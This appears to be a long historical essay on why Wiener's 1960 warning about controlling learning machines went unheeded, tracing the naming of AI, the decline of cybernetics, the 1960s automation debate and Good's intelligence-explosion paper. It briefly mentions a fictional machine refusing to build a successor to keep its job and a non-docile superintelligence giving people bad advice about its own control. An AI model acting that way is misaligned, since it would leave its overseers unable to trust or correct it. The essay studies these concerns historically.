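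The lecture made headlines. A clipping that Freethink reproduces reads "Machines That Think Held Evil", and some coverage treated Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler. Later in 1960, a newspaper reported that IBM experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over the world.

### Samuel's two replies

One of those experts was Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, the kind of learning machine Wiener had based much of his case on. In a published reply, quoted by Freethink, Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will. He also argued, contrary to Wiener, that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in.

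Samuel's reply was substantive. He knew more than almost anyone about how such a program worked, and he attacked Wiener's claim without mentioning his reputation. But he missed part of the argument. A machine without a will can still pursue a badly chosen purpose faster than people can follow, which was the danger in the war game and the bottle factory. Samuel worked for a company that sold computers, which is a reason to read him with some care, but he may simply have believed what he wrote.

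Samuel's tone was different in 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a commentary on a paper Wiener wrote in the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) called that paper level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article. He wrote that Wiener developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in his later years. This remark about Wiener's state of mind is close to what the isolation explanation predicts. But Samuel made it long after the debate, and during the debate he had argued with Wiener on the merits.

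Samuel made a better point about the earlier paper, which he dated to 1952. In it, Wiener saw no great harm in computers and thought the machine age could bring a great flourishing of prosperity and culture. He thought machines would always be far less complex than the brain. In a passage Samuel quotes, Wiener held that their dangers came not from "an independent will" but from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which the machine would embody. Samuel called this complacency and thought no one in 1952 could have foreseen how fast and cheap computers would become.

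Wiener's warnings changed between 1949 and 1960, and anyone who had followed them could fairly have asked which he believed. In 1949 he feared that learning machines would defy people's wishes, but in 1952 he played down the idea that they had wills of their own. In a 1954 talk to physicians, according to a text that Schultz (1999) posted to an internet mailing list, he cautioned that people must not let machines become their masters. By 1960 he was comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their owners.

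"Complacency" still seems too strong a word. A machine that embodies its makers' stupidity is dangerous in much the same way as one that does what they ask rather than what they should ask. Wiener held this idea throughout and changed his mind mainly about how independent machines could become. Samuel could hardly have known about the 1949 essay, which was still unread in the archive when he wrote.

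### What isolation can explain

Wiener's warning about control met two of the four degrees of heeding. People heard it and answered it, but nobody worked on the problem or acted on the warning. His isolation didn't stop the warning from reaching people, but it could explain why nobody worked on the problem, if researchers who might have done so stayed away because of him.

Some researchers probably did avoid Wiener. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, later admitted that he had wanted to. Wiener also had little to offer young researchers because he refused government and corporate money. The government paid for much of American science at the time, so without its grants he was badly placed to build a group around a new and speculative question. His lack of funding is a more convincing explanation of why his isolation mattered than his manners or his FBI file.

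But scientists used other ideas of Wiener's without liking him or working with him. Segal describes cybernetics fading as a field because specialists gradually absorbed its ideas into their own subjects. This partly fits the isolation explanation, since Heims described colleagues who took Wiener's mathematics but not his moral advice. The 1960 article, however, combined technical argument with moral advice. Much of it is about how learning machines work, and Samuel treated it as a technical claim that he could refute.

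Wiener also had powerful admirers. Dyson reports that Indian leaders, including Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, welcomed him and that he advised the government on industrial policy. He recommended technical institutes, and Dyson, perhaps generously, gives this advice some credit for India's later success in information technology. The Soviet government enthusiastically supported cybernetics. But Dyson mentions no work in either country on keeping machines under control. At home, Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, about automation. Reuther listened, but the issue was jobs rather than control of the machines.

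The simplest objection to the isolation explanation is that Wiener did not work on the problem either. According to Heims, he was busy in the mid-1950s with brain waves, devices to replace lost senses, quantum theory and his autobiography. His 1960 article comes closest to proposing research when it says that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance. He did not say how to do this, and he ended by urging scientists to use their imagination to examine where the new techniques might lead. Even a colleague who trusted him completely would have had no obvious experiment to run or theorem to prove.

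In the preface to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon". He then recommended that cyberneticists move on to new fields, so even a follower who took his advice would probably have worked on something else.

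## The naming of artificial intelligence and the decline of cybernetics

The decline of cybernetics probably contributed little to the neglect of Wiener's warning about control. American cyberneticians lost prestige from the late 1950s and much of their funding after 1970, but they had not worked on the control problem even when they had both. The founders of artificial intelligence, who took over much of the subject, knew of Wiener and disagreed with him. At most, the decline removed one field in which someone might later have taken up the problem.

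### Why McCarthy wanted a new name

In August 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer studying "artificial intelligence". His co-authors were Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It listed seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons and creativity.

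"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) did not mention Wiener or cybernetics, or suggest that intelligent machines might be dangerous. Its fifth topic was self-improvement, which it described as something a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out. The proposal treated this only as a subject "worth further study", but I. J. Good built his warning on the same idea ten years later.

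McCarthy explained the name about thirty years later, in a hostile review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays on the field by philosophers and sociologists. He wrote that he chose it partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought cybernetics' focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener "as a guru or having to argue with him".

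Cybernetics and artificial intelligence had a real technical disagreement. An analog machine represents a quantity by something that varies continuously, such as a voltage, and uses feedback to keep adjusting it. McCarthy came to think that progress would come from writing programs for digital computers. *The computer got it wrong* (Searson, 2022) quotes the historian Ronald Kline's summary of the split between the two fields, which contrasts symbols with continuous systems and psychology with neurophysiology.

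McCarthy gave another reason for the name in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). He recalled editing a collection of papers with Shannon, who wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. They called it *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian. When he named the summer project, he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". The two explanations are compatible, since he never said that avoiding Wiener was his only motive. Both are recollections from decades later, and in the review he was arguing against a writer who had credited AI's pioneers with many earlier influences.

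Neither account suggests that McCarthy was trying to escape a warning. Wiener had already published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, but his article in *Science* did not appear until five years later. McCarthy was not dropping an unpopular label either. In a review of Kline's 2015 history, *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, Stephan says that grant proposals mentioning cybernetics were in great favour in the 1950s.

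The new name did not completely separate AI from cybernetics. The proposal cited McCulloch and Pitts on networks of neurons, and Minsky later named both men as influences. Umpleby (2008) says in *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* that the people interested in the brain split from those interested in programs at Dartmouth, and that the two groups had little to do with each other afterwards. The split was probably more gradual, since McCarthy remembered that almost everyone came for short periods, did no real joint work and mostly carried on with what they had been doing.

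### How a field dies in a university

A university subject usually survives its founders because it has a department, which can hire new professors when old ones retire and award degrees that train people for those posts. American cybernetics had very little of this support. Umpleby writes that universities set up a few programmes, which usually closed when their founders retired or died. Most other cyberneticians kept their jobs in engineering, biology or anthropology, and their careers depended on colleagues in those subjects.

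Cybernetics had begun with a series of New York conferences on feedback in biological and social systems, chaired by McCulloch and funded by the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation from 1946 to 1953. No national society existed until 1964, and it owed more to the Cold War than to the conferences. The Soviet government was funding cybernetics generously, partly because some Soviet officials hoped it would help them run a planned economy, and people in Washington began to talk of a "cybernetics gap". By Umpleby's account, a lunch club whose members included staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and IBM founded the American Society for Cybernetics.

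Reviewers of Kline's book give the CIA a larger role. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, from Issues in Science and Technology, says that the agency created the society, while the British Society for Literature and Science's *Kline, Ronald R, The Cybernetics Moment* refers to its covert patronage. Umpleby, a former president of the society, mentions the CIA only as one member's employer. By all these accounts, the founders were worried about falling behind the Soviet Union, which gave them little reason to slow down and ask whether the machines were safe.

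The society usually had fewer than 400 members, held no meetings in the late 1970s and for a few years had a rival in Philadelphia. It also lost its journal in a dispute with the publisher. In 1987 its members decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, which studies the observer as well as the system being observed, and membership fell to about a hundred.

The word "cybernetics" was already losing favor by the time the society existed. Stephan reports that by 1964 many people thought it overused, and that engineers working on feedback had largely stopped using it. Wiener's fame had attracted enthusiasts from many fields, and some of their work disappointed. In *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, another review of Kline, Swann says that scientists came to see cybernetics as a fad. He quotes Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist famous for building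 robot tortoises, who complained that cybernetic theorems had rarely "predicted a novel effect or explained a mysterious one".

Historians disagree about whether cybernetics was ever a single field. Drawing on Kline, David Auerbach writes in his review in Issues in Science and Technology that cybernetics faded because its leaders died and younger researchers were less sympathetic. Umpleby thinks it may never have come together, because its members never agreed on fundamentals. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, who had attended the Macy conferences, took a similar view in 1968, saying that "the whole thing fragmented". If Umpleby and Mead are right, Wiener's warning had no strong institution behind it even before cybernetics declined.

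### The money

The Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois was the leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, opened it on 1 January 1958 inside the department of electrical engineering. According to Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000), the laboratory had almost no teaching duties and no curriculum in its first decade, and students earned their pay on research projects. Nearly all of its money came from outside the university. Müller lists 25 grants, 17 of them from the Air Force, Navy and Army.

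In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research with a direct and apparent military use. The laboratory had no such projects. Müller, in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, adds that the Air Force dissolved the office that had supported it and removed the two officials who had been the laboratory's main allies. In July 1970 von Foerster wrote to a colleague that he was in Washington almost every second week looking for money. By August 1972 he was paying his one remaining assistant himself. He gave up his professorship in 1974, and the laboratory closed within two years. According to an interviewer Müller cites, nobody at the university remembered it ten years later.

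The amendment can't be the whole explanation, because AI laboratories also depended on military money and were harmed much less. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that defence funding for AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, although researchers had to write more reports and show more tangible results. Von Foerster's group had moved towards philosophy, language and experimental teaching, and Hutchinson's *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world* says von Foerster had trouble persuading the Pentagon to fund this work. *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* also points out that American funders were unfamiliar with the philosophy and neurophysiology behind such work, while grants for computer projects were available.

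AI started with very little. In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky set up their project at MIT with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch. This changed in 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened a computing office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider argued that the military needed AI for its command systems. McCarthy later said that ARPA had new money and hardly consulted the scientific establishment. He said AI would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists and psychologists.

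| Year | For | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation, half of what McCarthy had asked for |
| 1960s | AI within Project MAC, a computing project at MIT | Roughly $770,000 a year, a third of the project's budget |
| 1970 | Biological Computer Laboratory | $69,875 requested from the Air Force for one year; the Air Force supported the work until 1972 |
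| 1972 | Biological Computer Laboratory | $917,841 requested from the National Science Foundation for four years; refused |
| 1973 | Biological Computer Laboratory | $16,000 requested from the POINT Foundation, which supported the project |

Even the laboratory's most ambitious request was for about $230,000 a year, less than a third of what one AI group at MIT had been receiving. The comparison is rough because one figure is a request and the other is a budget, but the request came later, so the gap is larger after adjusting for inflation.

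The money also gave AI the permanent posts that cybernetics lacked. At Carnegie Mellon, research that had begun in a business school grew into its own computer science department. The founders of the three leading laboratories won four of the first ten Turing Awards, computing's highest prize, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in *Communications of the ACM*. By the 1970s, a young researcher interested in intelligent machines had good reasons to join McCarthy or Minsky and almost none to become a cyberneticist.

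### Whether cyberneticians worked on control

In cybernetics, "control" refers to how a system regulates itself, not to how people keep machines in check. The designer of a thermostat takes the target temperature as given and works out how the device can reach it. A researcher could spend a career on such problems without asking, as Wiener did in 1960, whether people had set the right target and whether they would notice in time if they had not.

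Most cyberneticians seem not to have studied how to control thinking machines. The Air Force gave von Foerster's laboratory two grants for "Theory and Circuitry of Systems with Mind-Like Behavior" and another for a mathematical system for decision-making machines, but none of the laboratory's 25 grants has a title about keeping such machines obedient or checking their purposes. The laboratory's research plan for 1969 covered logic, linguistics, speech, physiology and the structure of systems, but not this subject. Titles are a crude guide, and the laboratory's hundreds of publications could include a stray paper on it, but a research programme would probably have appeared in these lists.

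Von Foerster was willing to issue public warnings. His "Doomsday" article, which warned about unchecked population growth, appeared in *Science* in 1960, the same year as Wiener's article on machines. His group then did a series of population studies. The country's leading cybernetics laboratory could therefore turn a warning into research, and it chose to do so with the warning about population growth.

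The social effects of cybernetics attracted some wider interest. Georgetown University hosted a conference on them in 1964, and some of von Foerster's last proposals were for public information systems to help citizens solve problems. Neither amounted to continuing work on whether machines would do what their owners wanted. The warning that they might not was mainly Wiener's, and he had already broken with McCulloch, whose version of cybernetics dominated in America.

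Cybernetics also lost its funding too late to explain the response to these warnings. Wiener published his popular book in 1950, when the Macy conferences were still being held and the word cybernetics helped to win grants, but no research on control followed. When his article appeared in *Science* ten years later, von Foerster's laboratory was two years old and would receive military money for another decade. Good's paper came out five years before the crisis at Illinois.

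Cybernetics lost prestige earlier, which could have hurt the 1960 article. A reader who thought cybernetics was a fad might have thought the same of its founder's warning. This is plausible, but Samuel did not use that argument in his reply.

There is also little sign that discussion of control lasted longer among the remaining cyberneticians. In America, family therapists and later management consultants took up the ideas of von Foerster's group. Those who still called their work cybernetics were mostly interested in how observers construct their knowledge, and were less concerned with machines than Wiener had been.

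### What AI's founders knew

The decline of cybernetics does not seem to have kept the warnings from the people who were building AI. Minsky had known Wiener, but told McCarthy that he disagreed with Wiener's ideas and so had not been influenced by them. McCarthy knew enough about Wiener to want to avoid arguing with him. Shannon had briefly studied under Wiener. Samuel presented his checkers program at the Dartmouth workshop, and four years later he answered Wiener's warning in print. By 1972 several founders of the field were giving their opinions on whether machines might take over.

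These men may not have read Wiener closely. McCarthy once asked a panel of AI pioneers whether any of them had read Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence early in their work, and none had. If they could miss the most famous paper on their own subject, they could also have missed the details of Wiener's argument. Younger researchers, trained after the two fields had separated, had even less reason to read him. But his warning had appeared in best-selling books and in *Science*, so they could have come across it outside a cybernetics department.

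They also had the money to work on it. The National Research Council says researchers at the leading laboratories regarded their first 10 to 15 years of ARPA support as essentially not tied to immediate applications, and the AI group in Project MAC had few specific objectives. A researcher there who wanted to study how a learning machine might pursue the wrong purpose would have had better computers and more freedom than anyone at Illinois.

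## The automation debate of 1949 to 1966

On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to the union leader Walter Reuther to warn him that factories might soon run without employees. Wiener explained in the letter, available online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, that a large corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic controls. He had no doubt about the technical answer, which was to build a small, cheap, fast computer, feed it readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells, and let it drive the shafts of the machinery, with more sensors to report what the shafts had done. Such a machine could run a car assembly line. Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years. If a war took workers away and employers hurried to replace them, large-scale unemployment might come within two years.

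Wiener had refused to advise the company, but he thought somebody else soon would, so he offered to back Reuther in either of two policies. The union could help make the machines and keep the profits for labour, or it could try to have the ideas suppressed. Wiener saw no future in competing with the machines, because anyone who competes with slave labour, human or mechanical, has to accept the conditions of slave labour.

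Wiener did not mention machines escaping control in the letter, although he raised that subject the same year in his unpublished essay for *The New York Times*. So Wiener himself had begun to separate the two warnings, giving a union leader only the one that a union could act on.

People thought Norbert Wiener's 1950 forecast of unemployment worse than that of the 1930s was overblown, his biographers recall in Technology and Society. It was easier to believe a decade later. According to Hong, American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Commentary's *Automation and the State* cited a government estimate that the new technology had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. Donald Michael, a social scientist, helped to popularise the word "cybernation" for this change with his 1962 pamphlet *Cybernation: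 The Silent Conquest*.

### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum arguing that computers were breaking the link between work and income. The three revolutions were in cybernation, weapons and human rights, but most of the text is about cybernation. Thirty-five people signed the covering letter or the printed pamphlet. They included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin, the Detroit car worker James Boggs, Tom Hayden of Students for a Democratic Society, and Michael Harrington, who had written a well-known book on American poverty. None of the founders of AI signed, and the pamphlet lists only one signer, a consultant named Louis Fein, as working in the computer field.

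The committee began by arguing that computers combined with self-regulating machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour. But most Americans could consume only because they held a job. A worker replaced by a machine fell back on unemployment insurance or welfare and bought less. Factories that could have supplied him then stood partly idle, and other people lost their jobs as a result. This would lead to poverty alongside unused capacity, and the committee thought the United States had already reached this point.

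Its evidence mixed official figures with estimates. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent throughout the 1960s. The committee estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out those who had given up looking. Output per hour of work had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than before. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had produced only about 200,000 through its own efforts.

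The committee proposed an adequate income for every individual and family as a matter of right, whether or not they worked. For the transition it also wanted public works, cheap housing, 100,000 more teachers a year and government licences to regulate the "speed and direction of cybernation". Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald dissented from this part because they expected machines to take the new jobs as well.

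A few phrases in the memorandum come close to warning that people could lose control of the machines. The committee wrote that cybernation was already reorganising the economic and social system "to meet its own needs". But the signers were afraid that markets would leave people poor and idle, and they wanted planning agencies to encourage cybernation. They would hardly have wanted more of it if they had doubted that the machines would do as people intended. Their whole remedy depends on the machines continuing to produce abundance for whoever society decides should have it.

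President Johnson's assistant counsel replied within weeks, thanking the committee and pointing out that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change.

### A commission with a ten-year horizon

A Senate subcommittee on employment and manpower considered the proposed commission in July 1964, at a hearing in the series *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). Congress passed the law creating it in August. Johnson appointed fourteen members, among them Reuther, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the economist Robert Solow and the civil rights leader Whitney Young. Thomas Watson of IBM joined the following summer after a member died. He dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM made and sold them.

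The law that created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress dealt mainly with jobs, but it also directed members to identify the effects of technology on communities, families, social structure and "human values" over the next ten years. That mandate was broad enough to include a discussion of machines that take decisions away from people. The ten-year limit was a more serious obstacle to such a discussion than the emphasis on jobs.

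*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission's report, started from output per hour of work, which had grown by 2 per cent a year before 1947 and by 3.2 per cent afterwards. Much of the improvement came from farming, and without farming the later figure was only 2.5 per cent. The commission called this a real acceleration but saw no sharp break with the past.

They then calculated that, to keep unemployment from rising, output had to grow by roughly the sum of the growth rates of productivity and the labour force, less a little for shorter working hours. They expected productivity to grow by 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, so output would have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year. From 1953 to 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year. After 1960, helped later by tax cuts, it grew by more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell even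 though nobody had held back automation.

| Date | US unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| 1953 | 2.9% |
| 1957 | 4.3% |
| 1960 | 5.6% |
| August 1964, when the commission became law | 5.1% |
| End of 1965 | 4.1% |
| Early 1966, as the commission finished its report | 4.0% |

Conversable Economist (2014) gives slightly lower figures for August 1964 and February 1966, about 5.0 and 3.8 per cent, perhaps because statisticians later revised the series.

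The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It held that machines helped determine who lost their jobs, but it blamed the high unemployment after 1953 on "passive public policy", which had let demand grow too slowly. Although this contradicted the Ad Hoc Committee's diagnosis, the commission partly agreed with its remedy. It recommended a minimum income for families who could not provide for themselves, and public jobs for people nobody else would hire.

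Reuther signed the report, but he and four other members complained that it lacked "the tone of urgency" its subject required. Their complaint was about poverty, discrimination and the slowness of government, and did not mention the factory without employees that Wiener had described to Reuther.

The commission's ten-year limit firmly ruled out the question of control, given its evidence on the speed of invention. Its studies suggested that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and another five to have much effect on the economy. The members therefore judged that most inventions that would matter within ten years were already in commercial development. By these estimates, a thinking machine that nobody had yet invented would have little economic effect in the period the commission was considering.

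Howard Bowen, the chairman, looked beyond employment in his introduction. He listed the fears that technology had aroused in recent years: annihilation by nuclear weapons, damage to the environment, harm to people's personalities from urban and technical life, and unemployment. He did not list machines escaping human control. Because he included other fears besides unemployment, the commission's focus on jobs probably does not fully explain the omission.

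### The counterattack and the exchange between Bell and Michael

By the time the commission first met, in January 1965, the public was in the middle of what McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, calls an "automation panic". That month several large magazines told readers to calm down. *The New York Times Magazine* published "Automation Is Not the Villain", by the management writer Peter Drucker. In *Fortune*, Charles Silberman wrote that social scientists, above all, had "wildly and irresponsibly exaggerated" the effect on employment. *Look* told the story of Romie Sears, who lost his job at a Lockheed plant to a machine, studied titanium and got a better-paid job at another Lockheed plant.

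Critics on the left found the timing suspicious. Dissent's *Real News and Automated Villains* remarked on how alike the articles sounded and called them an "all-out assault" on people who had pointed out the dark side of automation. Ludwig (1966) wrote in *Partisan Review* that their appearance so soon after Johnson chose his commission was about as "coincidental and spontaneous as a Presidential press conference". Neither offered proof that anyone had coordinated the articles. News of the commission alone would have given several editors the same idea.

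Ludwig observed that the two sides talked past each other because one described the upheaval that full automation could bring, while the other pointed to how little upheaval limited automation had caused so far. Both could be right, and figures from 1964 could not settle a disagreement about the future.

The exchange between Bell and Michael went much the same way. Bell's essay "The Bogey of Automation", in The New York Review of Books of 26 August 1965, attacked three claims he found in the Ad Hoc Committee's memorandum: that cybernation was a radical break with earlier machinery, that technological change was speeding up, and that continuing high unemployment was the proof. He called the first false and the second unprovable. He agreed that unemployment was serious but blamed it on an economy that had grown too slowly.

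Bell relied on surveys and economy-wide totals. A Labor Department study of 36 large industries found prospects for computers in production in only 14, and in six others only in the office. A survey of ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years, and that no more than 2 per cent of those displaced had lost their jobs altogether. The 2 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, as Bell himself explained, because the government was expanding and could find other work for people.

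Michael replied in The New York Review of Books on 25 November. He argued that averages hide the cases that matter early on, and repeated the secretary of labor's joke about a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer, who is comfortable on average. He said the past was a poor guide to the future because business had taken ten years to learn how to use computers and few firms yet used them well. He also said that Bell had misread him. Michael had written that cybernation would "disrupt" the labour market, and had deliberately avoided "unemploy" because many people would keep their jobs but find them changed beyond recognition.

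Bell replied rudely in the same issue of The New York Review of Books. He argued that if no model could predict how fast an industry would automate, as Michael said, then Michael had no basis for predicting vast disruption. Bell also cited evidence that the commission, of which he was a member, had been collecting, which indicated that no technology still unknown in 1965 was likely to be important before 1985.

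Bell was right about unemployment over the next few years. Military spending on the Vietnam War was also creating jobs by 1966, which makes the test less clean, but the unemployment rate had already fallen a long way. Michael's point about averages still holds, because great changes could have started in a few places without showing in a national figure. The two men disagreed about how quickly computers would spread and what would happen to the workers, but neither discussed whether people would be able to control the machines.

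### Simon's stenographers and Leontief's horses

Herbert Simon is the most revealing participant because he believed in thinking machines but dismissed the alarm about jobs. He was one of the founders of AI and made famously bold forecasts about it. He also studied organisations, and Mamo (2011), in *Post-Industrial Engineering*, argues that AI grew out of attempts to automate routine decisions in large organisations. In his book *The Shape of Automation*, Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. In a review, Gray (1970) summarised Simon's view that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, while the economy would go on looking much as it did.

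Simon's reasoning rests on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. Suppose a computer does arithmetic a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper and takes dictation a hundred times faster than a stenographer. It is better than people at both, but an hour of its time replaces a thousand hours of human work in arithmetic and only a hundred in dictation. As long as computer time costs money, a sensible firm will use the computer for arithmetic and hire people to take dictation. Simon therefore expected the share of bookkeepers to fall and the share of stenographers to rise. He and the commission both held that the total number of jobs would depend on demand.

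Simon had used the same idea in 1960 to describe the company of 1985. According to Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in flexible problem-solving, using their senses and hands together, and walking over rough ground to wherever these abilities were needed. Langlois thought Simon's essay had held up remarkably well.

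Heilbroner, who had signed the Ad Hoc Committee's memorandum, remained worried about the long run. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes his warning that human labour would gradually become redundant as machines "continue to invade society". Simon answered him in The New York Review of Books in May 1966. He wrote that unemployment was below 4 per cent and dropping after half a century of rapid technical progress, so economic institutions, not technology, determined how many people had work.

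The economist Wassily Leontief found the gap in this argument when he reviewed the commission's report for The New York Review of Books that December. He compared workers to horses. In 1910 the United States had 20 million horses, which were well fed and had been growing in number for as long as anyone knew. A commission on the future of horse labour, sitting in 1907, would have projected these trends forward and recommended a little more demand. Then the car, the truck and the tractor arrived. Horses were still relatively good at some tasks, but they lost their jobs because their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

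Leontief thought people would avoid what happened to the horses because people vote. In a rich democracy they could decide to share what the machines produced, so the issue was how to divide income between workers and owners. This is a good reply to the fear of mass poverty, but it works only if voters, through their government, can still decide what happens to the machines and their output.

Simon and the commission made the same assumption throughout the economic case, that a firm buys a machine when it is cheap enough and uses it for the firm's own purposes. From this they could work out how many people firms would hire, but they had no reason to ask whether the machine would do what its owner really wanted. Wiener raised that question in his 1960 article, and no answer they gave about employment could settle it, because the badly instructed bottle factory he described might keep every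 worker on the payroll until it went bankrupt.

Simon believed computers would be able to do anything a man can do, which made the question of control more pressing because some of them would be making important decisions. Yet when he listed the real problems that deserved attention instead of automation, he named population, poverty, the bomb and "our own neuroses".

### Whether the jobs debate displaced the warning about control

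If worry about jobs displaced worry about control, some people should have chosen to discuss jobs instead of control. An editor might have asked for an article on unemployment instead of one on runaway machines, or a Senate committee might have dropped a witness's remarks about control and kept those about wages. The number of articles about control should also have fallen in the early 1960s as articles about jobs increased, then recovered once unemployment had fallen. If the two worries simply coexisted, people should have raised both in the same years, and sometimes in the same article.

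In October 1964, at the height of the scare, *Fortune* published an article by Gilbert Burck called "Will the computer outwit man?". Kahn (2024) reports in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* that Burck had found fears of mass unemployment and fears for civilisation circulating together around the scientists. Burck's own warning was about control, as he thought computers would tempt people into giving up important decisions, "including moral and social ones". Three months later *Fortune* ran Silberman's reassuring article on employment. Wiener discussed both employment and control in *God and Golem*, also published in 1964.

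The argument about factories may even have helped spread a broader worry about control. Hong describes how critics in the 1960s extended their complaints about the automated factory to technological society as a whole. In 1964 the historian Lewis Mumford wrote that a system of machines and bureaucracy was escaping the control of even its own managers. He liked to cite the astronaut John Glenn, who took over the steering when his capsule's automatic controls began to fail. Mumford was criticizing something much larger than a thinking machine, and he gave computer scientists little they could test. Still, the jobs debate evidently did not prevent people from hearing his warnings about control.

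The dates also count against the idea that the automation debate displaced work on Wiener's control problem. Nobody had worked on the problem in the early 1950s, before automation became a national issue. After 1966, with unemployment down, the debate should no longer have held such work back. Good and Weizenbaum went on raising the question in the 1970s, but no research programme followed.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the jobs debate itself. Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, described linked machines that a few people at computers could control, the latest of them built "practically to repair themselves". Someone interested in control might have asked what happens when those few people make a mistake, but Theobald saw a threat to employment. The Senate also treated the matter as one of employment, assigning it to a subcommittee on manpower. This shows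 that the jobs debate had an established place in government, with experts and statistics available, and that the question of control had none. The jobs debate would have displaced that question only if someone had raised it with the subcommittee or the commission and been turned away, and there is no sign of that in their published work. Any evidence of it would more likely be in the letters and drafts in the commission's files.

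Today people argue in public about both job losses and the danger to humanity. Kahn describes professionals of all kinds who expect AI to take their jobs, and some of its leading developers who warn that it could destroy humanity. People can evidently pay attention to both worries at once, but we can't infer from this how much attention editors and officials could have given both in 1964.

The jobs debate may have done its harm later, by discrediting alarm about machines. Simon complained in his 1966 letter that the "bogeyman of automation" consumed "worrying capacity" that people should save for real problems, and in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy* he wrote of "imaginary bogiemen". A reader who had watched unemployment fall after the warnings could easily have dismissed Wiener's fears about control too. But Simon and Bell ridiculed claims about employment and abundance, and neither used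 the falling unemployment rate to argue that machines would stay under control.

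## Good's 1965 paper and the lack of a problem to work on

Much of the neglect arose because scientists who took the warnings seriously in the 1960s had no research problem to work on. In 1965 a laboratory could have run a small experiment on Wiener's worry about badly stated purposes with an existing program, but nobody had turned the worry into a question whose answer would have counted as progress. Good had the mathematics to do so, but he spent most of his famous paper from that year on how to build an ultraintelligent machine.

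### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good based the paper on talks he had given in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to electrical engineers in January 1963. The argument for an explosion fills a single paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities, so it could design better machines than people can.
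3. Those machines could design better ones still, and an intelligence explosion would follow.
4. People would then need to invent nothing more, provided that the first machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The second step almost follows from the definition, but the third needs more support than Good gave it. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but this depends on how hard each new improvement is. If every round of redesign makes the machines 10 per cent better, they are about 117 times as good after fifty rounds. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, they never become more than about 21 per cent better than they were at the start.

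Good did answer two other objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead. The second came from the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could already make human brains by having children. Good thought that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, though he gave no evidence for the figure.

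Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had impressed Wiener, accepted more of this argument than his public replies to Wiener suggest. Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel expected programs that would tell one machine how to design and build a more powerful one. Samuel denied that people would lose control, because someone would first have to show the machine how to proceed, which would take even greater understanding. Good thought the builders would need to understand less than that. He expected them to train a large network of artificial neurons much as they would teach a child, and he thought his theory of the brain would only partly explain what the network did.

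The condition in the fourth step is Good's warning about control, and it is somewhat circular. Good wanted the machine to tell people how to control it, so they would have to trust its advice before they had any way to make it trustworthy. A machine that was not docile could give them bad instructions.
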